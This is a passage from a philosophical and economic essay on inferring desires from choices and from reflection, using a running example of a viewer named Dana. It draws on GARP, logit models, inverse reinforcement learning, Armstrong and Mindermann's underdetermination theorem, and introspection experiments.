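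A high score means less when there are fewer choices. In the Berkeley simulations, 28.9 percent of random choosers scored above 0.90 with 25 choices, and 50.6 percent did with 10. With 10 choices, a fifth of them had no violations. More than half of the Dutch participants scored above 0.90, so as a group they did much better than random choosers. But an individual participant who scored 0.93 could still have made many choices at random.

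GARP is also easier to satisfy when there are more goods. Crawford and Tian give an example with two budgets in which 82 percent of the possible pairs of purchases satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95 percent do when there are three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. To violate GARP, a buyer must concentrate spending on goods whose relative prices changed in a particular direction, and there are far more ways to spread money over hundreds of goods than to concentrate it like that. Supermarket records that pass the test are therefore very weak evidence that a shopper has consistent preferences.

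Even when the test is demanding, passing it shows only that an agent's choices are consistent with one another. If Dana picks the comedy every evening because she is tired, she passes perfectly. One of the Berkeley participants put nearly equal numbers of tokens in the two accounts whatever the prices. Someone might do this because they hate risk, or because they want to get through 50 rounds without thinking. The test also doesn't show whether people would accept GARP as a rule if they thought about it.

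Failing the test doesn't show that someone lacks stable desires, either. The economist Murray Rothbard, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, objected that the procedure wrongly assumes that preferences stay constant over time. A person can have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Friday. Changing preferences are a plausible explanation for conflicts in years of shopping records, but a less plausible one for conflicts within a 90-minute session.

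### Fitting weights to Dana's choices

GARP deals only with rank, so measuring the strength of a preference requires a further model. The usual choice is the logit model, which uses how often someone picks an option to estimate how strongly it attracts them. In this model, the probability of choosing an option depends on its value divided by a noise scale, *σ* (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The agent almost always picks the option with the highest value when *σ* is close to 0, and picks almost at random when *σ* is very large.

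With only two options, the formula is simple. If *d* is the comedy's pull minus the documentary's, then

P(comedy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*σ*)).

On evenings when Dana is tired, the comedy's pull on her is 2 and the documentary's is 1.5, so *d* is 0.5. If *σ* is 1, the probability that she watches the comedy is 1 / (1 + 0.607), or about 62 percent. It was two in three when her moods varied evenly between −1.5 and +1.5, so the prediction depends on what kind of noise we assume.

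An observer infers weights from choices. If Dana watches 62 comedies and 38 documentaries in 100 evenings, the estimate of *d*/*σ* is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49. That is close to the true value of 0.5, and a longer record would usually bring the estimate closer. But 0.5 is the net pull, and several different sets of desires can produce it.

Three accounts of Dana's desires all predict that she will choose comedies on 62 percent of tired evenings. In the first, her desire to learn has a weight of only 1.5, so she wants amusement more than learning. In the second, the weight is 3, but tiredness interferes with the desire's effect on her choice, as we stipulated at the start. She then wants learning more than amusement, and her choices are misleading. In the third, the weight is 3 and nothing interferes, but she also has a desire to avoid effort, which counts 1.5 against a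 documentary when she is tired. Her evening choices then accurately reflect everything she wants.

Watching Dana on rested evenings as well would let the observer rule out the first account, which still predicts comedies on 62 percent of evenings, while the other two predict only 27 percent. But if documentaries take effort only when she is tired, the other two accounts predict the same choices in both conditions. Offering her an undemanding documentary might distinguish them. If Dana only wants to avoid effort, she should be keener on it than on an ordinary documentary, but if tiredness weakens the effect of her desire to learn, she should not. This test assumes that tiredness works in one of these two ways. If tiredness instead makes demanding documentaries in particular less motivating, she would also be keener on the undemanding one, and the test could not tell the accounts apart. The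 observer has to decide which account is true before calling her evening choice a mistake.

### What the noise hides

The logit model also fixes weights only relative to the noise. A difference of 5 with a noise scale of 10 gives the same 62 percent as a difference of 0.5 with a noise scale of 1. So Dana may have a mild preference and choose steadily, or have a strong preference and choose erratically. Suppose a friend watches comedies on 73 percent of evenings, which corresponds to *d*/*σ* = 1. The friend's preference for comedy may be twice as strong as Dana's with the same noise, or just as strong with half the noise. We can't tell which from how often they each choose comedies, though how long they take to decide might help.

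The interpretation of the noise also matters. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually treat it as a part of the agent's rewards that the agent can see but the researcher can't. On this reading, if Dana watches a documentary on a tired evening, something about that evening made her want it more. Machine learning researchers get the same formula by giving the agent a direct preference for varying its actions. Matějka and McKay (2015) derived it for someone who has to make an effort to learn about the options, so some choices may be mistakes due to inattention. All three readings give the same percentages, but choices are much better evidence of desire on the first than on the last.

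### Means and ends

Most choices affect what happens later, which creates another ambiguity. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer desires from sequences of choices, and computer scientists use a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust describe one application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time against hills, safety and scenery. The researchers then recommended routes that were 16 to 24 percent better by their own measure of quality.

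But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, behaviour does not fix the rewards behind it, however much data there is, because we can move value from a later outcome to the action that leads to it without changing what the agent does. Suppose a student studies in the library tonight and passes an exam tomorrow. Passing is worth 10 to him when it happens, and he discounts tomorrow's rewards by a tenth, so studying is worth 9 tonight. Another student doesn't care about the exam but enjoys studying itself, which is worth 9 to him. As long as studying leads to passing, they make the same choice, even though the first wants to study as a means and the second for its own sake. If the exam is cancelled, the first student will probably stay at home, and we can tell them apart.

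### Beliefs and available options

People choose according to what they believe about their options. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about her next meal.

A false or uncertain belief can also make a desire look weaker than it is. Suppose Dana wants to learn with weight 3 and is never tired, but thinks a documentary has only an even chance of teaching her anything. The documentary's expected weight is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and she again watches comedies on 62 percent of evenings. If she learned that documentaries were more informative than she thought, she would switch to them.

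We can't first infer an agent's beliefs from her behaviour and then work out her desires, because, as Beck notes, we can infer beliefs from behaviour only if we already know what she prefers. Inferring both together is harder unless we assume more about how she chooses. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that people decide how much attention to pay to their options, and that attention is costly. Under suitable conditions, a researcher who knows how choices vary with the features of the options can then recover first the desires and the cost of attention, and then the beliefs, even if the beliefs are wrong. If people pay attention in some other way, the method may attribute to them beliefs that they don't have.

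Another limit is that people can choose only among the options they have. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, considers people who care about equality as well as their own prosperity. If one person's choices have a negligible effect on equality, and caring about equality doesn't change how she ranks her private options, her best choice is whatever serves her private aims. Her purchases will then look selfish however strongly she wants an equal society, though she might give up much of her income if she had the power to set taxes. We can't infer from the purchases of people without that power whether they want equality, just as we can't infer from people's purchases whether they want a sports car if they could never afford one.

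### Separating aims from ways of choosing

These ambiguities have a general form. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which gives the agent's aims, and a planner, which turns those aims into behaviour and includes the agent's habits, biases and skill. To infer the aims from behaviour, an observer has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce what the agent does.

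Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any behaviour. This is because, for any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour, so it can be paired with any reward function. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every possible situation.

This allows some strange interpretations of Dana that fit everything she will ever do. Perhaps she wants nothing and puts comedies on mechanically. Perhaps her only desire is to do whatever she in fact does, and she satisfies it perfectly. Or perhaps she always picks the action she likes least.

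Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange pairs, because they are among the simplest that fit the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour. Each of the strange pairs needs little more than that, since a short instruction is enough to construct it from the behaviour.

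They also show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent's aims from their exact opposites. On a sensible account, Dana wants to learn and to be amused, and chooses fairly well. A second account reverses every desire, so that she wants to stay ignorant and bored, and also reverses the planner, so that it treats each aim as if it were its opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. Written as a program, the second is longer only by the few symbols needed to write two minus signs.

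A third claim, that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer aims from behaviour. These arguments show that a sensible account is complicated, but not that anything simpler would produce the same behaviour. A person's actual desires and biases may well be the shortest explanation of the many things they do. Even then, the strange accounts would be only slightly longer, and the reversed account would be almost exactly as simple as the sensible one.

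A critic could object that the argument would also undermine physics, since physicists could replace their laws with a law that whatever happened had to happen. But physicists can often settle for the account that predicts best. That doesn't help someone who wants to know what Dana desires, because the sensible account and its reversal make exactly the same predictions and differ only about her desires.

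Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what people are likely to want, or how well they choose, that don't come from observing their behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. People do make such assumptions and often agree about them, since otherwise they couldn't agree so often about what others want. For example, most of us assume that people choose better when rested than when exhausted. This assumption is reasonable, and it favours the view that Dana wants to learn. But an observer who relies on it can't claim to have inferred her desires from her choices alone.

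The theorem applies to speech as well as to purchases. Whatever Dana desires, some planner would produce her remark on Sunday that she wants documentaries. Treating that remark as a report of her desires therefore also requires an assumption, though a different one.

### Commitment

Sen raised another difficulty in his essay *Rational Fools* (1977), where he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured upsets you, and you try to stop it, you act partly from sympathy, because your own welfare depends on theirs. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. In the clearest cases, a person acting from commitment chooses an option they expect to be worse for themselves than another available option.

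Sen objected to economists' use of a single ranking to represent a person's choices, interests, welfare and view of what ought to be done. These can differ when a person acts from what Sen called commitment, for example by choosing an act because he thinks he ought to. His choice then doesn't show that he expects to gain from the act, and it may not show that the act appeals to him.

For example, Omar finds a wallet with £200 in it and hands it in, though he needs the money and nobody would have known. Keeping the money attracts him with weight 4 and returning it with weight 1, but his sense of duty adds 5 to returning it, so returning it wins by 6 to 4. Lena also returns a wallet, with the same totals, but she does it because she enjoys surprising people with good news and has no thought of duty. An observer who concludes from Omar's choice that returning the wallet appeals to him more than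 keeping the money is wrong.

Omar does prefer to return the wallet in the total sense, just as Jill preferred water to wine. Hausman argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that economists use "preference" in this sense, and should. Sen's objection does little to undermine choice as a measure of total preference, but it matters if we want to know how much each motive weighs. For example, if the owners told both finders to keep the money, Omar would gladly keep it, while Lena would still want to give it back.

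### Whether preferences are just patterns of choice

One response to all these difficulties is to say that, in economics, a preference simply is a pattern in what someone chooses, not something further that the choices are evidence of. Beck separates this controversial claim from a set of mathematical tools, such as Afriat's theorem, and from the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices, both of which are also called revealed preference theory. An economist who accepts the controversial claim can still use "prefer" in a different sense outside work, as when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine and means something about her state of mind.

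Philosophers usually give two arguments against the claim that preferences are patterns of choice. One is that the claim is false if we need to know someone's beliefs before we can infer their preferences. The other is that preferences are supposed to help explain choices, and a pattern of choices can't explain itself.

A defender can answer the argument from belief by saying, following Christopher Clarke, that "preference" is a technical term. Saying that someone prefers falafel to a kebab then means that she would choose falafel in certain circumstances, which can include her beliefs about what is on the plate. The philosopher Francesco Guala replies that this brings back the psychological states that the theory was meant to avoid.

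Thoma accepts that economists need to consider an agent's beliefs but denies that they need to consider her motives. She proposes that they describe each option as the agent sees it, and include a feature whenever the agent would choose differently if she believed it was absent. Beck asks why some features affect the agent's choice and others don't. The obvious answer is that she cares about some and not others. If so, economists who follow Thoma's rule have to look for the same information as those who ask what the agent cares about, under another name. Thoma could reply that they can find the relevant features by experiment, without any view about motives. That would be enough to predict what people buy, but it wouldn't explain the experiments' results.

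Thoma also argues that no mental state plays the role that preferences play in economics. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make these choices consistent, economists have to rank detailed options, such as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. Ordinary desires are not so detailed, and there is little evidence that people form a separate attitude to each combination. Beck answers that the whole process that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings can count as her preference, even if she is aware of only part of it.

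Desire weights explain this example rather well. The woman needs only a desire for the taste and a stronger desire to stay calm, which affects her choice only when something threatens her calm. These two desires can generate all the detailed rankings, just as ten weights can settle every comparison in Pollock's argument. So Thoma's example is a problem for the view that people have all their preferences in mind, but not for the view that their preferences come from desires.

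Kate Vredenburgh defends the theory against the argument from explanation by suggesting that one choice may explain another. On a popular account of causation, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would also change the second. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and would also choose a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. Beck asks us to imagine an intervention that changes only the first choice, as if someone pushed her hand towards the tea. She would still choose the coin toss for coffee, because the underlying state that made her favour coffee hasn't changed. That state explains both choices, and the first choice doesn't explain the second.

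Vredenburgh also suggests treating a claim about preferences as a claim about how someone's choices depend on the context. Beck agrees that this sometimes works, but thinks it hides something important in a case from Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and he is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. Tony's regret is good evidence that he wants the fair. It is easy to see why if his preference is a state of mind that affects both his feelings and his choices, but much less clear if his preference is only a pattern of choices.

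*Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* defends the more limited claim that patterns of choice can explain behaviour well when many different states of mind would produce the same pattern, and in some cases where the environment is an important cause. This is plausible for large groups. If a tax on petrol makes people drive less, it may not matter that some are saving money and others have discovered that they like cycling. But to learn what one person desires, we need to know which of these reasons applies to them.

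Even if the defenders are right about how economists should use the word, we can still ask whether the pattern in someone's choices matches what they want.

### Predicting choices in changed circumstances

An observer can use choices as evidence of desires without taking every choice at face value. A claim about someone's values should predict both what they do now and what they would do in quite different circumstances, such as with better information or different expectations about other people. To make such predictions, the observer needs a good model of the whole person, including their beliefs, habits and abilities as well as their desires.

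This requirement distinguishes most of the pairs above that look alike. Tony would give to the fair if he expected his neighbours to give, but Vince would not. Sam would leave the wasabi alone if someone told her what it was. The coffee drinker's choices on quiet days fit both the claim that she always prefers coffee and the claim that she prefers it when she doesn't need to be calm, but only the second correctly predicts what she drinks before a meeting.

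The changes can be modest. An observer can predict what Dana will choose on a Saturday after a good night's sleep, or after a friend tells her that a certain documentary is excellent, and then easily check whether the prediction was right. But nobody can observe what she would choose if she knew everything and reasoned perfectly.

The requirement does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every circumstance. The account on which Dana wants to learn and its perfect reversal will both pass every such test. So will the accounts based on interference and on a desire to avoid effort, if we describe them so that they always have the same effect. We can dismiss the reversed account as absurd. That is a normative assumption, though nobody is likely to dispute it. But interference and a desire to avoid effort are both ordinary,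 and people who know Dana well could reasonably disagree about which keeps her watching comedies.

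## Inferring desires from considered judgement

We can't tell from Dana's choices whether tiredness interferes with her desire to learn or whether she also wants to avoid effort. It is natural to ask her, because she remembers more of her life than any observer has seen and can think about it when she is rested. But thinking about what one wants can have several effects, and only one of them is to measure desire.

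### Detecting, changing and judging

Suppose Dana remembers that she talked about a documentary on glaciers for a week, but had forgotten most comedies by the morning after she watched them. She concludes that her desire to learn is stronger than she had thought. If she is right, she has detected a desire she already had. But reflection might also change the desire, for example if thinking about glaciers makes her curious about volcanoes and so strengthens her desire to learn. Or she might decide that learning is a better use of an evening than laughing. That is a judgement about what is worth wanting, and she could make it regardless of what she desires.

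In all these cases she might say, "I really want to watch documentaries", and we could not tell from her words which had happened, or whether her judgement had partly made itself true, as Baker thinks it can.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) discusses an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. If you want to know the time, you have good reason to charge your watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and you would have no reason to improve the watch. Some philosophers hold that things are good for a person because the person would want them after ideal reflection. Enoch uses the analogy against them, asking why they appeal to ideal reflection rather than to the person's actual desires.

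For someone measuring desires, Dana's desires exist before she reflects on them, so it makes sense to have her reflect when she is calm and well informed. The difficulty is to make her judgement more accurate without changing the desires it measures. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) notes that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses, and says that we need a "perturbation theory" to account for this. Physicists can calculate how much a cold thermometer cools a cup of tea, but psychologists have no equally exact way to calculate the effect of reflection.

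### Three idealising procedures

Several philosophers and economists have tried to say what a person would want after reflecting perfectly. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those shown in the person's behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotions. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, "always reasoned with the greatest possible care", and were in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice.

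Railton's procedure has an extra step. We imagine A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances, and no faults in reasoning about means. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's place, which differs from asking what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ doesn't need more information because he already has it all, but he may well want A to look for some.

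Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

To see what this tells us about Lonnie's desires, suppose he wants to feel better with weight 5 and wants a taste of home with weight 2. He thinks milk has an 80 percent chance of making him feel better and clear liquids a 40 percent chance. In fact milk has no chance and clear liquids have a 90 percent chance.

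| | Milk | Clear liquids |
|---|---|---|
| With Lonnie's beliefs | 0.8 × 5 + 2 = 6 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| With the facts | 0 × 5 + 2 = 2 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

Learning the facts reverses his preference, but the weights of his two desires stay the same. If a doctor explains the facts and he then asks for water, we learn that he wants to feel better more than he wants a taste of home. We couldn't learn this from his craving for milk, because he thought milk would give him both. The procedure helps to detect desires when it is used this way.

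Information about what something is like can instead create a new desire. Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want it. Full information would make this person want pineapple. That may show that pineapple would be good for them, which is what Sobel and Railton are interested in, but they don't have the desire yet, so it can't be measured.

Sobel replies to Enoch that a desire based on a false picture of its object is not a desire for that object as it is. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In Sobel's sense, she wants only the marriage she imagines. But Sobel grants that we can still sensibly say she desires to marry him, and a measure on which she has no such desire would be inaccurate.

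Donald Hubin's alternative, which Sobel also discusses, stays closer to actual desires. Someone's disappointment at getting what they thought they wanted suggests that they never wanted it for its own sake. Perhaps the woman wanted a happy marriage and believed that this man would give her one. Hubin's approach uses information to separate means from ends, as the doctor's explanation did for Lonnie.

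Richard Brandt's procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, departs furthest from measurement because it can change the desire it examines. To test a desire, a person repeatedly pictures the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives. Suppose a man dislikes everyone with a certain accent because a cruel teacher had it. If he keeps reminding himself that accents have nothing to do with cruelty, the aversion may fade. Brandt would then call it irrational, even though the man really had it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that a procedure for modifying childhood associations separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

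### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb questioned whether anyone could have the complete information that such theories require. Sobel's example is a first kiss. You can't compare all your possible first kisses by experiencing them, because after one of them you have already kissed somebody.

*Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument, describes two ways of constructing the informed person. In the serial version, she experiences her possible lives one after another, but her memories of earlier lives affect how later ones seem to her. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next. Earlier lives then don't affect her judgements of later ones, but her judgements may conflict, and it isn't clear how to combine them.

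Velleman pointed out that the same fact can be represented in many ways. A smoker can learn about lung disease from a table of death rates or from a film of someone struggling to breathe, and the film will probably have more effect. Requiring "full information" doesn't settle which representation should count, so Brandt's therapy could give different results depending on which one is used.

According to Norlin's (1995) review of the article, Rosati contrasts choosing between ice creams with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. You can taste liquorice ice cream without acquiring new tastes, but to fully appreciate either of these lives you have to be a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be too changeable to have a settled character on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that people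 would care what such an adviser wanted, since someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary version of them loves it.

Defenders have several replies. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a roughly accurate ranking, as we do when we compare ice creams. Anton Tupa argues that one can assess a life without taking the point of view of the person living it. Rosati worries that people may have ideals at odds with their present motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting those ideals among their motives.

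Railton had already considered whether there would be a single verdict. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, several options are tied for best. There may also be a definite verdict, since we often know how one new belief would change what someone wants, as with Lonnie and the milk, and we could in principle add beliefs one at a time until we reached A+. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference. That is doubtful. Dana may end up keener on science if she hears a moving account of a scientist's life before learning how dull most research is than if she learns these things in the opposite order.

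These objections weaken reflection as a measure of desire less than they weaken ideal reflection as a definition of what is good, because a measure can be useful without being perfect. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require full information, and that a theory could require only what the person is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, similarly argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want you to want depends on what it could reliably convey to you. Researchers are also limited by what they can convey. They can tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated, but they can't tell Dana what it would be like to have spent forty years as a geologist.

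It would be hard for anyone else to know what a fully informed adviser wants. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, a miserable traveller who wants to turn on the radio and doesn't know there is a music festival nearby. We might predict that the informed David would want him to go because David is already a music fan. Zhuang objects that the value of going would then depend on David's present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. That dependence is an advantage if we want to know what David desires. But we still have to find out what the desire is for, since, as Zhuang notes, some fans enjoy the atmosphere of concerts and not the music.

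### The addict and Huckleberry Finn

Two famous cases seem to support opposite conclusions about reflection. In the first, which Harry Frankfurt described in 1971, an addict wants both to take a drug and to refrain from taking it. He hates his addiction and wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does, but he takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt held that the addict makes one of his desires more truly his own by siding with it. Someone who sees only that he takes the drug will conclude that this is what he wants, but the addict's considered judgement seems to be the better guide.

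The second case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed it in 1974. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who owns him, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to tell them the truth. He says the man is white, then despises himself for being weak. His conduct seems to be a better guide to what he desires than his judgement that he should turn Jim in.

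Huck, however, had considered what he ought to do, not what he wanted, and his answer reflected what he had grown up hearing about slavery. He might well have discovered what he wanted by asking himself how he would feel if the men took Jim away. So the case shows that judgements of duty are a poor measure of desire, but not that people can't detect their desires by reflection.

The addict's case is also weaker evidence for reflection than it looks, because Frankfurt's claim is about which desire is the addict's own, and a person can reject their strongest desire. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker named Jack who decides after much soul-searching that he should quit, but seldom resists the urge to light up. Harsanyi points out that "Jack's desire to quit is stronger" can mean that he feels it more intensely, that it moves him more effectively,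 or that he would prefer it to be satisfied. Only the last of these is true of Jack.

Harsanyi accepts Jack's considered view as his real preference partly because Jack has sought medical help, so he is using a choice to check a judgement. A researcher could do the same with the addict. If he signs up for treatment while calm but takes the drug when the craving comes, the researcher has two conflicting choices to explain as well as a judgement. Harsanyi doesn't assume that people who reflect will always reject drugs. If an addict thinks carefully and decides to continue, Harsanyi counts that as the addict's real preference, and he treats a dying patient's decision for or against painkillers the same way.

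We may learn more about ourselves than about the addict and Huck from our reactions to these cases. Joshua Knobe, writing on The Experimental Philosophy Blog in 2024, describes a woman named Sandra who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people say that the craving is not part of her true self. In a reversed version, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could use it to fit in with her friends. If rejecting a desire made it less truly hers, people should say the same of the aversion, but they tend to say that it is part of her true self.

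Knobe's explanation is that people think someone's true self draws them towards what is good. In experiments that George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe published in 2014, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good, and participants with different moral values judged the same people differently. A team led by Julian De Freitas later found that people in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia tend to see the true self as good, and that even people with a low opinion of humanity do so.

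This explanation fits both of the philosophers' cases. Most readers approve of giving up drugs, so they side with the addict's judgement, and most approve of protecting Jim, so they side with Huck's conduct. Separating the effect of reflection from that of approval requires a case in which neither desire seems better, such as Knobe's example of Sandra, who is torn between two university subjects. She stays up at night reading about one, but always concludes on reflection that she should study the other. Most people say that the desire to study the first comes from her true self. Their answers don't show that this desire is stronger, only that observers see it as more truly hers. But they do mean that anyone who trusts reflection because of the addict's case, or conduct because of Huck's, needs another reason.

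### Asking for weights

Suppose a researcher measures Dana's desires directly by asking her to divide 100 points between learning and amusement according to how strongly she wants each. Her weights are 3 and 2, so an accurate answer would be 60 and 40. She gives 67 and 33, which means she thinks she wants learning about twice as much as amusement.

The researcher has to specify how much learning and how much amusement Dana should compare. If she compares everything she could learn in her life with one evening's laughter, her points will be of little use for predicting her choice of films. The researcher could therefore ask about trade-offs between definite amounts, such as how many comedies would make up for missing one documentary. The accurate answer is one and a half, if each comedy satisfies her as much as the one before, but Dana says two. The researcher could also ask what chance of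 seeing a documentary, with no film if she loses, would be as good as seeing a comedy for certain. The accurate answer is two in three, but she says one in two.

Dana's answers agree with one another but are all wrong in the same direction. Their agreement shows that she has understood the questions and can do the arithmetic, though it doesn't rule out a bias that affects every answer.

Self-image could produce such a bias. Dana has to estimate her weights from memories and feelings. She likes to think of herself as cultivated, so she recalls the glaciers easily and dismisses the evenings when she laughed until she cried. If this adds 1 to the apparent weight of learning, she reports 4 to 2. If it instead takes 0.5 off amusement, she reports 3 to 1.5, which is the same ratio. Harsanyi calls preferences spurious when people pretend to have them because they seem fashionable or sophisticated,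 and eventually convince even themselves. Dana's case is milder because she does want to learn and only exaggerates how much.

We stipulated that Dana has only two relevant desires. A real person might also want to be cultivated, as Beaulieu's reply to Rosati allows. If that desire has weight 1 and documentaries satisfy it, a documentary is worth 4 to her in total and a comedy 2. Her judgement about the films is then correct, and her only mistake is to attribute the whole difference to learning. The researcher could look at her choices on rested evenings. In the logit model with a noise scale of 1, she would pick the documentary on 88 percent of evenings if wanting to be cultivated influences her choices, but on 73 percent if it only affects how she answers questions. The researcher could also ask her about an equally informative film that nobody would find impressive, such as one on how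 drains work. If she says she wants to watch that film much less, her answers about documentaries probably don't reflect only a desire to learn.

People may also give poor answers because they haven't learned enough about the options. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes a way to give them a reason to learn more. It starts from a standard method in which each participant states the most they would pay for a product. The researcher then draws a price at random, and participants buy at that price if it is no higher than the amount they stated. Since the stated amount affects whether they buy but not the price, they do best to state what they think the product is worth to them. But the method gives them little reason to find out whether they are right.

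Camara and colleagues add a prediction task. Before stating their own values, participants predict the average of the values that everyone will state, and the researcher pays them more for better predictions. Suppose an advertisement has led most people to overestimate a product. Someone who suspects that her own true value for the product is a clue to what others will state can improve her prediction by working out that value. With large enough rewards, people keep investigating until their remaining errors are unrelated to one another. In a large group those errors cancel out, so the average stated value comes close to the average true value.

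The proposal recovers the average reliably only if participants settle into a favourable pattern of behaviour, though the estimate should always be at least as good as one based on what participants believed beforehand. Camara and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can give a similar guarantee for some other statistics, such as how many people would buy at a given price. We also can't infer anything definite about Dana from the average, because her errors don't cancel out in her own answer.

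The model assumes that each participant can learn how much they value something with enough effort. That is reasonable for a product they can try out. But if self-image distorts everyone's view of their desires and nobody can correct for this, a larger reward won't help them judge those desires more accurately.

### What people know about their reasons

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know why they do things. In one study, shoppers compared items of clothing laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost item about four times as often as the leftmost, whichever item was on the right. When the researchers asked for reasons, the shoppers talked about qualities such as the fabric. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

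In another study, some participants memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and then named a detergent. They were more likely than others to name Tide, but gave reasons such as liking the box. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which words would affect which answers. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' beliefs about what had influenced them, but not the actual influences. This suggests that the participants relied on the same common-sense theories as the outsiders instead of observing their own minds.

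These studies test whether people know what caused their choices, which is different from knowing what they desire. Dana can know that she wants to learn without knowing why she put on a comedy. But the results cast more doubt on judgements about desire weights than on judgements about overall preferences. Someone who says that learning matters twice as much as amusement is judging how much each contributes to a film's appeal, which is close to the kind of question that Nisbett and Wilson's participants got wrong.

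Looking for reasons can also alter what people report. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, whose rankings by experts at a consumer magazine ranged from 1st to 44th. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 among these students and 0.55 among the others. A second experiment, in which students chose college courses, found a similar effect.

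A student may prefer the jam that the experts ranked 44th, so ratings that disagree with the experts can still be accurate about the student's own tastes. But Wilson and Schooler assigned the students to groups at random, so the two groups probably started with much the same tastes. Writing down reasons therefore either made the ratings less accurate about those tastes or changed the tastes themselves. A likely explanation is that students gave too much weight to the features of a jam that were easiest to put into words. Dana may have the same problem, because it is easier to explain what is good about a documentary than why a joke is funny.

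In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter counting those they reported later. Many who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. The team later swapped jams and teas in a supermarket, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In a survey on moral questions, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one of two answers that the researchers had secretly reversed.

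A person who fails to notice a swap may have had only a slight preference between two similar faces or jams, so the experiments don't show that people are equally unaware of what they want most. A parent would almost certainly notice a swap of children. The moral survey is harder to dismiss, because people often care about moral questions.

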